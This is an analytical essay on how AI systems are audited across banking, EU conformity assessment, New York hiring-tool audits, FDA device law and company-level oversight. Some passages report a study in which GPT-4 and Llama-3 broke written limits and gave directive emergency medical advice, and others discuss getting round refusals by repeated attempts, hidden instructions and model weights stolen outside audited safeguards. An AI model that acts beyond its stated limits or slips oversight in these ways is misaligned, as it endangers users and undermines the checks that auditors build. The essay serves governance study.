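The regulators want experts to carry out what they call "effective challenge". These experts need the skill to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. They can be the bank's own employees. Internal auditors have the separate role of checking whether the bank's validation work is rigorous, without repeating it.

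Of the three regimes, the one for narrow models best meets the three preconditions. A bank that keeps a full inventory of its models can identify the subject of an audit precisely. Its criteria are measurable performance thresholds, but it sets them itself, so a lenient bank could pass a poor model. Its evidence is years of loan records, but these don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so outcomes analysis may not reveal that a model is turning down good borrowers. Vendors may also refuse to give banks the code, data or methods behind the models they sell, although regulators still expect banks to validate those models.

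However, the validation serves the bank. The guidance does not call for banks to publish the results, and it focuses on financial loss and bad decisions by the bank, so a model could pass even if it treated some applicants unfairly. Customers therefore cannot tell from the validation whether a credit score is fair. Other laws deal with discrimination in lending.

The guidance is also not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, along with the agency's handbook on model risk.

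SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving", but other kinds of AI remain in scope. A bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for the excluded systems. The regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, because a chatbot that answers all sorts of questions has no single outcome to check, and a poorly suited test could give a bank false confidence. But the exclusion depends on the technology, not on how the bank uses it. If a bank replaced its credit-scoring model with a generative model that read applications and recommended which to approve, the guidance would no longer cover the model, even though the decision would be just as important to the applicant and the bank could still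 compare the recommendations with repayments. The regulators could have kept outcomes analysis for narrow uses like this one and excluded only the harder uses.

### Conformity assessment for high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess high-risk systems before putting them on the market. These are either stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and biometric identification, or AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as medical devices.

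Providers, usually the companies that developed the systems, assess most stand-alone systems themselves. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 43*, hiring and credit-scoring systems go through a procedure called internal control. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then checks its technical documentation against the Act's rules, such as those on data, human oversight and accuracy, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. The procedure does not involve a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess products.

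Biometric systems can face a stricter procedure. A provider that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards may choose between internal control and a notified body. If those standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only some of them, it generally has to use a notified body unless it follows common specifications issued by the European Commission. AI in regulated products follows the product's existing assessment procedure, which may involve a notified body. Any high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification.

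Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general requirements into something a company can test. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it asks recognised European bodies to write the standards, reviews them and, if satisfied, lists them in the EU's Official Journal. If a system conforms to a listed standard, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

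The standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The others were still in development then.

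EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links the standard to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have such a system. An assessor could use the standard to check whether the maker of a hiring tool has a procedure for testing it, but a tool tested under a good procedure may still perform poorly. Checking the procedure also doesn't settle how accurate the tool must be or how much its selection rates may differ between groups.

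These delays have pushed back the whole regime. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to its preamble, compliance became more burdensome than expected because the standards were late and national governments were slow to set up conformity assessment. The rules now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until December 2027, a company can sell a hiring tool in the EU without a conformity assessment under the Act.

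The way the EU writes its standards has also drawn criticism. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters for audits because the standards bodies may end up deciding how much error or bias is acceptable, and people outside the industry have a stake in those decisions.

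The EU defines well what is being assessed. The provider must state the system's intended purpose, and the rule on substantial modifications determines when an old assessment no longer applies. The evidence should also be good, since the provider holds the training data, test results and design documents. The main weakness is the criteria. Mökander and colleagues asked for verifiable criteria when the AI Act was still a draft, and five years later most of the standards that could supply them are unfinished.

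Vague criteria are more of a problem when providers assess their own systems. Internal control would not count as assurance under ISAE 3000, because the provider acts as its own auditor. The Act also treats missing standards unevenly. A notified body generally has to assess a biometric system when standards are missing, presumably because somebody independent should then judge whether the system meets the law. Providers of hiring tools and credit scores make that judgement alone even then.

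### Independence, access and consequences

Researchers were criticising audits of narrow systems before most of this evidence existed. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed people who worked on algorithmic audits and called for mandatory independent audits against clear standards, with the main findings open to outside review. In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane and colleagues compared audits by regulators, journalists, academics, consultants and others, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. The evidence from New York supports both papers, more strongly on some points than others.

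New York requires auditors to be independent. They cannot have helped develop the tool, and they cannot work for the employer or the vendor or hold a financial interest in either. But the employer hires the auditor, and an auditor known for harsh reports may find fewer clients. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that described tools as having "passed" its tests even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or employers may not have posted the failed audits, and outsiders cannot tell which.

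Poor access limits some audit conclusions more than others. Wright and colleagues point out that most employers lease their tools, so employers and their auditors usually can't examine the vendor's software and training data. An auditor can still calculate an impact ratio from records of who applied and who was selected, but would need the vendor's help to find out why the ratio is 0.60 or whether a change to the tool would raise it.

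In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City because of the law but still used them elsewhere. Applicants in other cities therefore still faced the same tools without an audit.

The strongest defence of Local Law 144 is that the city meant it to inform job seekers and encourage employers to choose fairer products, not to ban biased tools. Job seekers could then avoid employers with bad results. A pass mark of 0.8 would also be crude, because a decision about one applicant could move a small group's ratio across it, and employers would have a reason to tune their tools to the threshold. These are fair arguments against an automatic ban, but a city could instead require an employer with a low ratio to investigate and explain it. The argument about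 informed job seekers is weaker, because the students often failed to find an audit within half an hour, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

Many of the faults could be fixed without changing what auditors calculate. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. Employers would have to keep old audits online and identify the version of the tool, which would stop them from quietly replacing a bad report. This would not catch employers who decide that the law does not cover them, so the city would also need the power and staff to check those decisions.

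New York's regime has a poor record partly because outsiders can study it. Gerchick and colleagues could find random test data and impossible ratios only because employers had to publish their audits. Nobody outside the banks and their regulators can check model validation this way, and the EU's internal control will leave most of the detailed evidence with the provider. Few similar problems have been reported in those two regimes, but that is weak evidence that their checks are better.

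## Can an audit built for one use cover a model with many uses?

The checks on hiring tools, credit scores and high-risk systems in the EU all start from a stated use. An auditor needs to know the use to decide which cases to sample, what to measure and how much error to accept. For a credit-scoring model, the cases are the bank's loan applicants, the measure is how closely predicted defaults match real ones, and the acceptable error depends on how much money the bank can afford to lose. If a landlord used the same model to choose tenants, the auditor would have to sample rental applicants, measure how well the model predicts unpaid rent, and set a new limit on error, because a wrong rejection could deny someone a home.

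A general-purpose model has no single intended use. A chatbot might draft a wedding speech for one user and advise another whose child has swallowed a battery. A 2% error rate would hardly matter for wedding speeches but would be alarming for advice about swallowed batteries, and an average over all requests would hide the difference. An auditor can audit the model for one use, but the conclusion then covers only that use.

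### How much a clean test result proves

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 300 requests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1% and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. This is an example of the rule of three, which says that after n trials without a failure, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n.

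A chatbot with ten million uses a day could stay within a 1% failure limit and still fail 100,000 times daily. To show that it fails no more than once a day, the auditor would need 30 million trials without a failure, equal to three days of real use. The rule applies to narrow models too, but a hospital tool that reads 300 scans a day would fail only about three times a day at the 1% limit, and a radiologist might catch the errors.

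The rule holds only if the trials resemble real use. The auditor of a narrow model can usually draw such trials from records of the same task. For a chatbot, even a random sample of conversations can mislead. Suppose 1% of conversations concern medical emergencies and the chatbot gives bad advice in half of them, but makes no other mistakes. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, so a random sample of 300 conversations would contain no failures about 22% of the time. The auditor would then correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 1%, even though the chatbot would be giving 50,000 people a day bad advice in an emergency.

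The auditor could run 300 trials on emergencies alone, but drug doses, legal deadlines, electrical repairs and every other use in which mistakes are serious would each need another 300. If the auditor instead spread 300 trials evenly over 50 uses, each use would get six, and six trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 39%.

Test results can also differ from real use because of how people interact with a model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. Some participants got help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used any source they liked. According to EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?*, the models on their own identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but the people using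 them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out information or misunderstood the replies. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but an auditor would have to test them with real people to know.

### Intended use in American device law

Medicine is a useful test case because much of American medical device law depends on intended use. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, treating or preventing disease, among other purposes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority over software only if it meets that definition. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the agency has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most makers used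 a procedure called 510(k), in which they show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, partly by comparing the intended uses of the two.

Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a medical device, including tools for hospital administration and for encouraging a healthy lifestyle. It also excluded some decision-support software for health professionals, provided they can review the basis for each recommendation. Under FDA guidance, such software becomes a device if it gives a specific directive about diagnosis or treatment. Advising on an emergency also makes it a device, because the doctor has no time to check the reasoning. The FDA has indicated that decision support for patients generally counts as a device too.

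General chatbots mostly fall outside these rules because their developers say the products are not meant for medical advice. So if two products gave the same answer to the same patient, only the one whose maker claimed a medical purpose would need FDA authorisation.

There is dispute over how far a disclaimer can settle a product's intended use. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives people wellness guidance based on health data they upload. Team Consulting's *Regulation by design* (2026) quotes its disclaimer, "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". The same month, the FDA updated its guidance on wellness products, under which it leaves low-risk tools alone if they make no claims about diagnosing or treating disease, as Mondaq's *FDA Relaxes Restrictions Over Wearables and AI Decision Making Tools* explains. But Martin (2026), in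 *AI in Medicine*, argues that the real intended use of ChatGPT Health includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them for care. On that view, it is an unregulated medical device that the FDA should be obliged to act against.

### An experiment with device-like advice

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep general models from acting like medical devices. They gave 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 scenarios from five medical specialties. Each session began by telling the model that it was a decision-support tool without FDA authorisation. The model was instructed to support a health professional's judgement without replacing it, and to avoid specific directives, especially in emergencies.

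The researchers then asked for advice on preventive care, then for help with an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and finally pleaded for help while posing as a desperate intern who did not know what to do. They ran each scenario five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each request. They also repeated the procedure with a longer instruction that contained 48 examples from the FDA's guidance.

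Both models' final answers on preventive care followed the rules, although Llama-3 sometimes began a device-like answer and then replaced it with a refusal. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice in 100% of its responses and Llama-3 in 52%, and the 48 examples changed neither rate. In response to the intern's plea, GPT-4 gave such advice 80% of the time after the short instruction and 68% after the long one, while Llama-3 did so 36% and 76% of the time. Users could therefore get device-like advice with a plain request about an emergency, without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions).

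These percentages come from only five scenarios, and five runs of one scenario are not five independent cases. Both models are also long out of date. Weissman and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of instructing the models might have worked better, and that FDA guidance is not binding. The experiment is still good evidence that a written restriction can fail to keep a general model within an intended use.

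It also shows that the advice itself is hard to judge. Weissman and colleagues considered all the models' suggestions clinically appropriate, but the recommendations they list from Llama-3 include aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither. An auditor of medical answers would need written criteria for each condition and probably more than one expert to apply them.

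Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators either find better ways to hold a model to its approved use or create a new route for authorising "generalized" decision support. They also mention approving firms instead of individual products, but warn that this would give uncertain guarantees of safety. They add that nobody yet knows how best to assess a system with such broad uses.

### What the FDA has done since

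The FDA has since cleared at least one product that uses a language model. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that UpDoc, a clinical AI company, received a 510(k) clearance letter dated 23 December 2025 and announced it in June 2026. UpDoc describes its product as the first device software that uses language models to interact with patients. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a fixed protocol operates behind the patient's conversation. This design avoids the intended-use problem by keeping the general model away from the medical decision. The design may also explain why MedTech Dive still reported in September that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

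On 18 August 2026 the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not change policy or count as draft guidance. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA lists uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use among the risks. The FDA also accepts that these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for its usual method of extensive testing on a representative sample.

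The FDA's alternative borrows from how medicine assesses doctors, who qualify without being tested on every patient they might meet. A maker would first test the finished device against up to ten elements, including whether it recognises emergencies, signals uncertainty and gives consistent answers to rephrased questions. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Innolitics describes five ways to do this, from running the device on past patient records to a prospective clinical study. An intermediate option is running it alongside normal care and recording its answers without letting them affect treatment. The FDA left open how many cases each study would need, and asked whether closer monitoring after release could make up for greater uncertainty beforehand.

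This approach replaces an endless list of situations with a short list of abilities, a real advance for auditors, who need criteria. But as the randomised trial showed, good scores on an exam of abilities may not carry over to real patients. The approach also still depends on intended use, because the device's use and risk determine which of the ten elements apply. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA did not say which generative AI functions count as devices. A developer that denies any medical purpose could therefore avoid the exam.

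Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments by the October deadline. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) opposed tests of general "competency" and asked for evaluation of specific tasks under a defined intended use. The Chamber represents device makers and model developers, who would probably find narrower tests easier to pass. Its proposal would still give auditors clearer criteria than a general exam, but it works only for products whose makers have defined an intended use.

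### Refusals and disclaimers as limits on scope

A simpler way for developers to avoid being held to a field's standards is to train a general model to refuse requests in that field or add a disclaimer to its answers. If a chatbot reliably declined every medical question, an auditor could reasonably leave medicine out of the audit.

The refusals would then need their own audit. If a model refuses 99% of forbidden requests, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The model also has to identify which requests to refuse. For example, a conversation about holiday plans can turn into one about whether chest pain is a reason to cancel the flight. The FDA's proposed tests of whether a device stays within its scope cover this kind of drift, as well as emotional manipulation and hidden instructions.

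Manheim and colleagues have good reason to see refusal as a partial and temporary safeguard. It is partial because the model keeps the ability it refuses to use, so a clever prompt can bring it out, and anyone able to train the model further can remove the refusals. It is temporary because developers keep changing their models and have commercial reasons to relax restrictions. OpenAI, for example, now invites people to upload their health records.

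Their other objection is that refusing requests in restricted fields does nothing about systemic risks, the AI Act's term for large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause through their abilities or their reach. Manheim and colleagues do not develop the point, but financial advice illustrates it. Ten thousand human advisers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If ten million people ask one model how to react to a fall in share prices, and its answers slightly favour selling, they may all sell at once. No single answer would be bad enough to refuse, and an audit of individual answers might find nothing wrong.

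Disclaimers are weaker still, since the model gives the answer anyway. Manheim and colleagues consider them legally ambiguous and ethically insufficient because people act on the advice regardless. The FDA takes a similar view of devices. Innolitics reports that, under its framework, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an answer that tells the patient what to do any less directive.

### Must a general model meet every field's standards?

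Manheim and colleagues go further, arguing that if people can get a model to provide a service, its developer has an ethical duty, and perhaps a legal one, to make sure the model does so responsibly. General-purpose systems capable of high-risk functions could therefore be subject to many fields' standards at once. For example, a single model might generate design files for dental implants, design car parts and make content for online games. Its implant work should meet stricter standards than its car part design, which in turn needs more oversight than its game content.

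The best argument for this is equal treatment. A company that builds an app for assessing symptoms has to show the FDA that the app is safe and effective. A chatbot that gives the same assessment poses at least as much risk to the patient, but its developer avoids the requirement because the chatbot also has other uses. That would give companies a reason to make products broader and describe them more vaguely. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) applies this reasoning to mental health and argues, based partly on documented harms including suicides, that regulators should treat language models with therapy-like functions as medical devices.

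People also ask chatbots medical questions, whether or not the developers intended that use. According to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*, the nonprofit research organisation ECRI ranked misuse of chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026.

Cost is an obvious objection. Suppose an auditor identified 200 regulated tasks that a model can do and wanted to show a failure rate of at most 0.1% on each. By the rule of three, that takes 3,000 trials per task without a failure, or 600,000 answers in total. If an expert spent ten minutes grading each answer, the grading would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. At $200 an hour it would cost $20 million, and much of the work might have to be repeated for each new version of the model. An acceptable model would also fail some tests by chance. If each test wrongly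 failed such a model one time in twenty, it would fail ten of the 200 on average.

These problems are manageable for a fixed list of tasks. A leading developer could afford $20 million, though a small one could not. A failed test could lead to a retest or a restriction on that use without blocking the whole model. Other AI models could do much of the grading. The FDA is considering this, provided that the grader is as independent as a human expert would have to be. Innolitics, which sells such services, suggests having experts grade 1,000 reports and training a model on their grades to handle the next 9,000. A similar split would cut the 100,000 hours to 10,000.

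The list of tasks is the bigger difficulty. A list of everything people can get the model to do has no end, and it grows whenever someone finds a new prompt. An auditor could never show that the list was complete, so the full claim fails the requirement for suitable criteria.

Another objection is that these duties belong to deployers, the companies and professionals who use a model for a particular purpose. A hospital knows its patients and what it wants the system to do, so it can specify the population, the measure and how much error is acceptable. The FDA's approach is similar in that it would have the device's manufacturer evaluate the finished product, and would not evaluate the underlying model separately.

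But deployers often lack the necessary evidence. A device maker may not know what data went into another company's model, or when that company will change it. The FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily file this information with the agency in confidence, but recognises that they have little incentive to do so. Hospitals and doctors are even further removed from the model. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that their representatives have told the FDA that technology companies should answer for the safety of generative AI devices because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. These groups have an interest in avoiding liability, but they are right that the makers have the evidence.

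A consumer chatbot often has no separate deployer. When someone describes their symptoms to ChatGPT at home, OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer. The objection is therefore strong for products that other companies build on a model, but weak for chatbots that developers offer directly to the public. Audits at more than one layer might each cover part of the work.

The last objection is that people would lose useful services. A developer that had to meet 200 sets of standards might find it cheapest to refuse all 200 tasks. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) argues that consumers want access to diagnostics and that lighter regulation provides it. The article also quotes an estimate that wide adoption of AI could save $200 to $360 billion a year in health spending, but that figure covers AI throughout health care, so it is weak evidence about chatbots.

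The case is stronger in emergencies. Telling a bystander to give naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, meets the FDA's criteria for device-like advice. But it is also standard first aid, and someone could die if the model refuses. A good standard would therefore penalise needless refusals as well as bad answers, as the FDA proposes to do for devices.

But the benefits also need evidence. In the randomised trial, people with a chatbot did no better than people who used whatever source they liked, so they would have lost little without those particular models. Today's models may well do better, and a developer that believes so could test this with the same kind of trial.

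A narrower version of the claim holds despite these objections. A developer would have to meet a field's standards if it promotes its model for work in that field or if many people foreseeably rely on the model for such work. This would cover ChatGPT Health on both grounds, but it would not cover a general chatbot just because someone once managed to make it design a dental implant.

This version still gives an auditor something to check, because promotion leaves a public record and reliance shows up in usage logs. If users asked what to do about a symptom in one in 500 of a chatbot's ten million daily conversations, that would be 20,000 conversations a day. Someone would have to decide how many are enough for medical standards to apply. The auditor would also need to draw the sample of conversations independently, since a developer that classified its own logs could label many of those 20,000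 as wellness rather than medical.

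## Should the audit cover the model, the application or the company?

Developers hold most of the evidence about a general-purpose model, but the companies that build products on it know who will use those products and for what. Few auditors see both kinds of information. Some researchers would therefore split the audit into layers, while others would focus on the finished application or on the developer as a whole.

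### Layered audits

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed three kinds of audit. A governance audit examines the company that develops the model. The auditor reviews how the company manages risk, checks that it keeps a dated record of how it built the model, and maps who is responsible for what. A model audit tests the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it for a product. An application audit examines a product built on the model and continues while the product is in use, because the product's effects may change.

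The model audit is hard to design because the auditor has to judge the model without a particular use in mind. Mökander and colleagues suggest two approaches. The auditor can examine properties that don't depend on use, such as whether the training data is complete and consistent, though this takes a lot of resources for very large datasets. Or the auditor can test the model on many possible uses and combine the weighted results. They would start by assessing the model's performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness, and how hard it is to extract training data from it.

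Their example of a test for truthfulness is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions across 38 fields. They warn that a strong score would not show that a model is truthful in a specialised field. Each field has only about 21 questions on average, so even answering all 21 correctly would rule out only error rates above about 13%.

Each audit should also supply information to the others. For instance, the governance auditor might confirm which uses the developer intended for the model. The developer could then restrict its licence to those uses, and the application auditor could check whether a product stays within them. Mökander and colleagues think the three audits give effective assurance only if auditors coordinate them in this way.

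Manheim and colleagues divide the work similarly, into system, governance and application audits. Their system audit checks whether models meet a baseline for ethics, safety and transparency, so it resembles the earlier scheme's model audit. They would adapt governance audits to each industry. Their application audits would add standards based on a model's intended or actual use.

They would also have auditors look at training while it is under way, partly because an attacker who tampers with the training data may leave no visible trace in the finished model. A model audit that begins after training could miss the tampering.

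### One model in three products

Manheim and colleagues describe a model that produces design files for dental implants, car parts and online games. If its developer sold access to a dental laboratory, a car maker and a games studio, the layers might apply as follows.

| Audit | What the auditor might check | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Whether the developer tests each new version, records faults and warns customers about changes | The developer's management |
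| Model | How closely design files match the requested dimensions, and what the model does with impossible requests | The developer |
| Implant application | Whether implants fit and bear the load, and whether a dental professional approves each design | The dental laboratory |
| Car-part application | Whether parts pass strength tests, with stricter tests for brakes than for door trim | The car maker |
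| Game application | Whether objects suit the players' ages and avoid copying other studios' work | The games studio |

An application can make up for a model's faults. Suppose the model auditor finds that 98% of the design files are accurate to within a tenth of a millimetre. If the dental laboratory measures every file and catches 99% of the inaccurate ones, about one file in 5,000 will be both inaccurate and approved. A rival laboratory might use a better model that gets 99.5% of files right, but check nothing. One in 200 of its approved files would be inaccurate, 25 times as many. The first laboratory's product would be safer despite its less accurate model, and auditors who examined only the models could not have known this.

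### The case for auditing applications

Safety engineers have traditionally judged a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that means particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this "downstream" safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. They contrast it with "upstream" work on frontier models, where researchers study questions that apply to any product, such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

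In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge safety by looking at a model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so the only way a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails is to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences elsewhere, for example in software that scans incoming mail.

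They make a similar point about disinformation. Even if a model never wrote anything false, someone could present its accurate summaries of true news stories in a misleading way. An auditor who measured only the model's truthfulness would find nothing wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think their argument is weaker for accidents and other failures. They accept that some material, such as images of child sexual abuse, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce it. They also think studying models is a sensible way to understand the harm when people rely too heavily on flawed legal or medical advice. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe's reply, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it. This view is more useful for audits because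 it lets the auditor choose the layer that suits the claim being audited.

The phishing example is also out of date. In 2024 a model typically wrote one email for a person who did everything else. An agent that builds the fake login page, writes the email and sends it has access to the whole plan, so an auditor can reasonably test whether it refuses. A careful criminal could still give each step to a separate agent so that none has the whole plan.

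New software can also make an old conclusion about a model unreliable, even when the model itself has not changed. Manheim and colleagues give the example of AutoGPT. Before 2023, people assumed that models that only produced text could not carry out projects with many stages. That was correct until AutoGPT and similar programs combined several instances of a model to pursue longer plans. They write that no internal audit based on how models were used at the time had tested for this risk.

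This is good evidence that auditing the model is not enough, but auditing only applications has problems too. A fault in a general-purpose model can appear in every product built on it, and a dental laboratory cannot inspect the model's training data. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that uses a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system.

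The number of applications is another difficulty. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A standard for application audits therefore needs a way to exclude trivial uses.

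### Four ways to mistake a part for the whole

Brundage and colleagues think auditors should treat the company as the most important unit. Their main reason is the risk of an "abstraction error", in which an auditor examines one part correctly but readers draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. They describe four ways this can happen.

Portfolio blindness comes from auditing only a company's most visible or best-behaved system. A developer might submit its public chatbot while its engineers use another version with fewer safeguards and access to the company's own code. The auditor could correctly conclude that the chatbot is well controlled, but a reader who took the report as a verdict on the whole company would miss the riskier system.

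Configuration drift is a change in the settings or software around a model. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot that can only answer questions, and a month later the developer lets it send emails and relaxes one of its filters. The model is the same, but the audit report no longer describes the product accurately.

A third error is to assume that safe parts make a safe whole. A model might refuse to break into a company's network, but agree in separate conversations to list the network's computers, write a script and draft a message to an employee. Someone could combine the answers into an attack. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe two models, a powerful agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker one with some. An auditor might accept each of them and miss what they could do together. An auditor could also overestimate the risk from a model with worrying abilities when strong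 controls keep that risk low.

Boundary mismatch means judging a company's security by its best-protected point. A developer may carefully monitor customers' access to its model but leave the model's weights (its trained parameters) on poorly protected servers. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

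To avoid these errors, they want the lead auditor to examine the company's models and systems, its governance and its computing hardware. Examining the hardware helps the auditor check what the company discloses. If a developer's declared training runs and products account for only 80% of its chips' working time, the auditor can ask what used the rest, which might be failed experiments or an undisclosed model.

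The four errors are a strong argument against reading too much into a narrow audit, but a weaker one for making every audit cover the company. A dental laboratory choosing a design tool mainly needs to know about the version on sale. An auditor can provide that information without interviewing the developer's executives, as long as the report names the version and settings. Brundage and colleagues allow audits of single components but want auditors to relate their conclusions to the company as a whole. An insurer or government worried about what the developer might do next would need an audit of the whole company.

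Company auditors also have no standard method for combining findings about models, staff and chips into one judgement, so for now two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company. Brundage and colleagues call for research into an organisational safety case, a structured argument about the whole company, backed by evidence. Their proposal also covers only developers, so it would leave out the dental laboratory, the car maker and the games studio.

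### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan make a related argument about the law. They think rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers as companies, not to particular models or uses. Both also contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues, so the two proposals don't support the same idea independently.

Some of the risks they describe do not come from a model's properties. A foreign government could steal a valuable training method and use it to build its own models. An employee could sabotage the developer's safety systems, or executives could quietly abolish a committee meant to restrain them. Testing the developer's models would not reveal any of this.

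Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicines. Little that a company does after shipping a drug can make that drug more dangerous, so American law regulates drugs mostly one product at a time. A safe financial product can quickly become risky if the bank behind it is badly run, so regulators also supervise the bank. They think frontier AI is more like banking, because developers keep changing their systems and have to keep defending them against new attacks.

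To argue for auditing the process, Manheim and colleagues point to medicines, whose safety nobody can judge just by looking at the finished product. They also note that the FDA regularly inspects drug companies and publishes the results. The United States both approves individual drugs and inspects the companies behind them, and AI audits could likewise examine both the product and the company.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Past spending is easy to verify from a company's accounts, though planned spending is harder to check. The law counts only work on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning at least comparable to typical human cognition. An auditor would have to decide which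 projects fit that description, which again requires a definition of general AI.

A high spending threshold spares start-ups, which Ball and Ramakrishnan count as an advantage. But small models can be very capable, and they point out that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months. Their rule would cover a small model from a large developer but not an equally capable one from a small developer. They don't consider how to regulate narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, so those would need separate rules.

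### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

One kind of company-level audit is already available. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes that govern how an organisation develops, provides or uses AI. These cover matters such as risk, data quality, security, ethics and algorithm testing. An independent certification body audits the system and, if it meets the requirements, issues a certificate.

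A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for these certifiers. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025 to supplement its general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), explains that it has extra rules on staff competence because this certification market is new.

The final draft from ISO/IEC (2025) sets out these rules in detail. Certifiers must define the knowledge their audit teams need for the client's field of AI and its use, such as image recognition in healthcare. No single auditor needs all of this knowledge, as long as the team has it. The length of the audit depends partly on how many people at the client work on AI. After issuing a certificate, the certifier monitors the client and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

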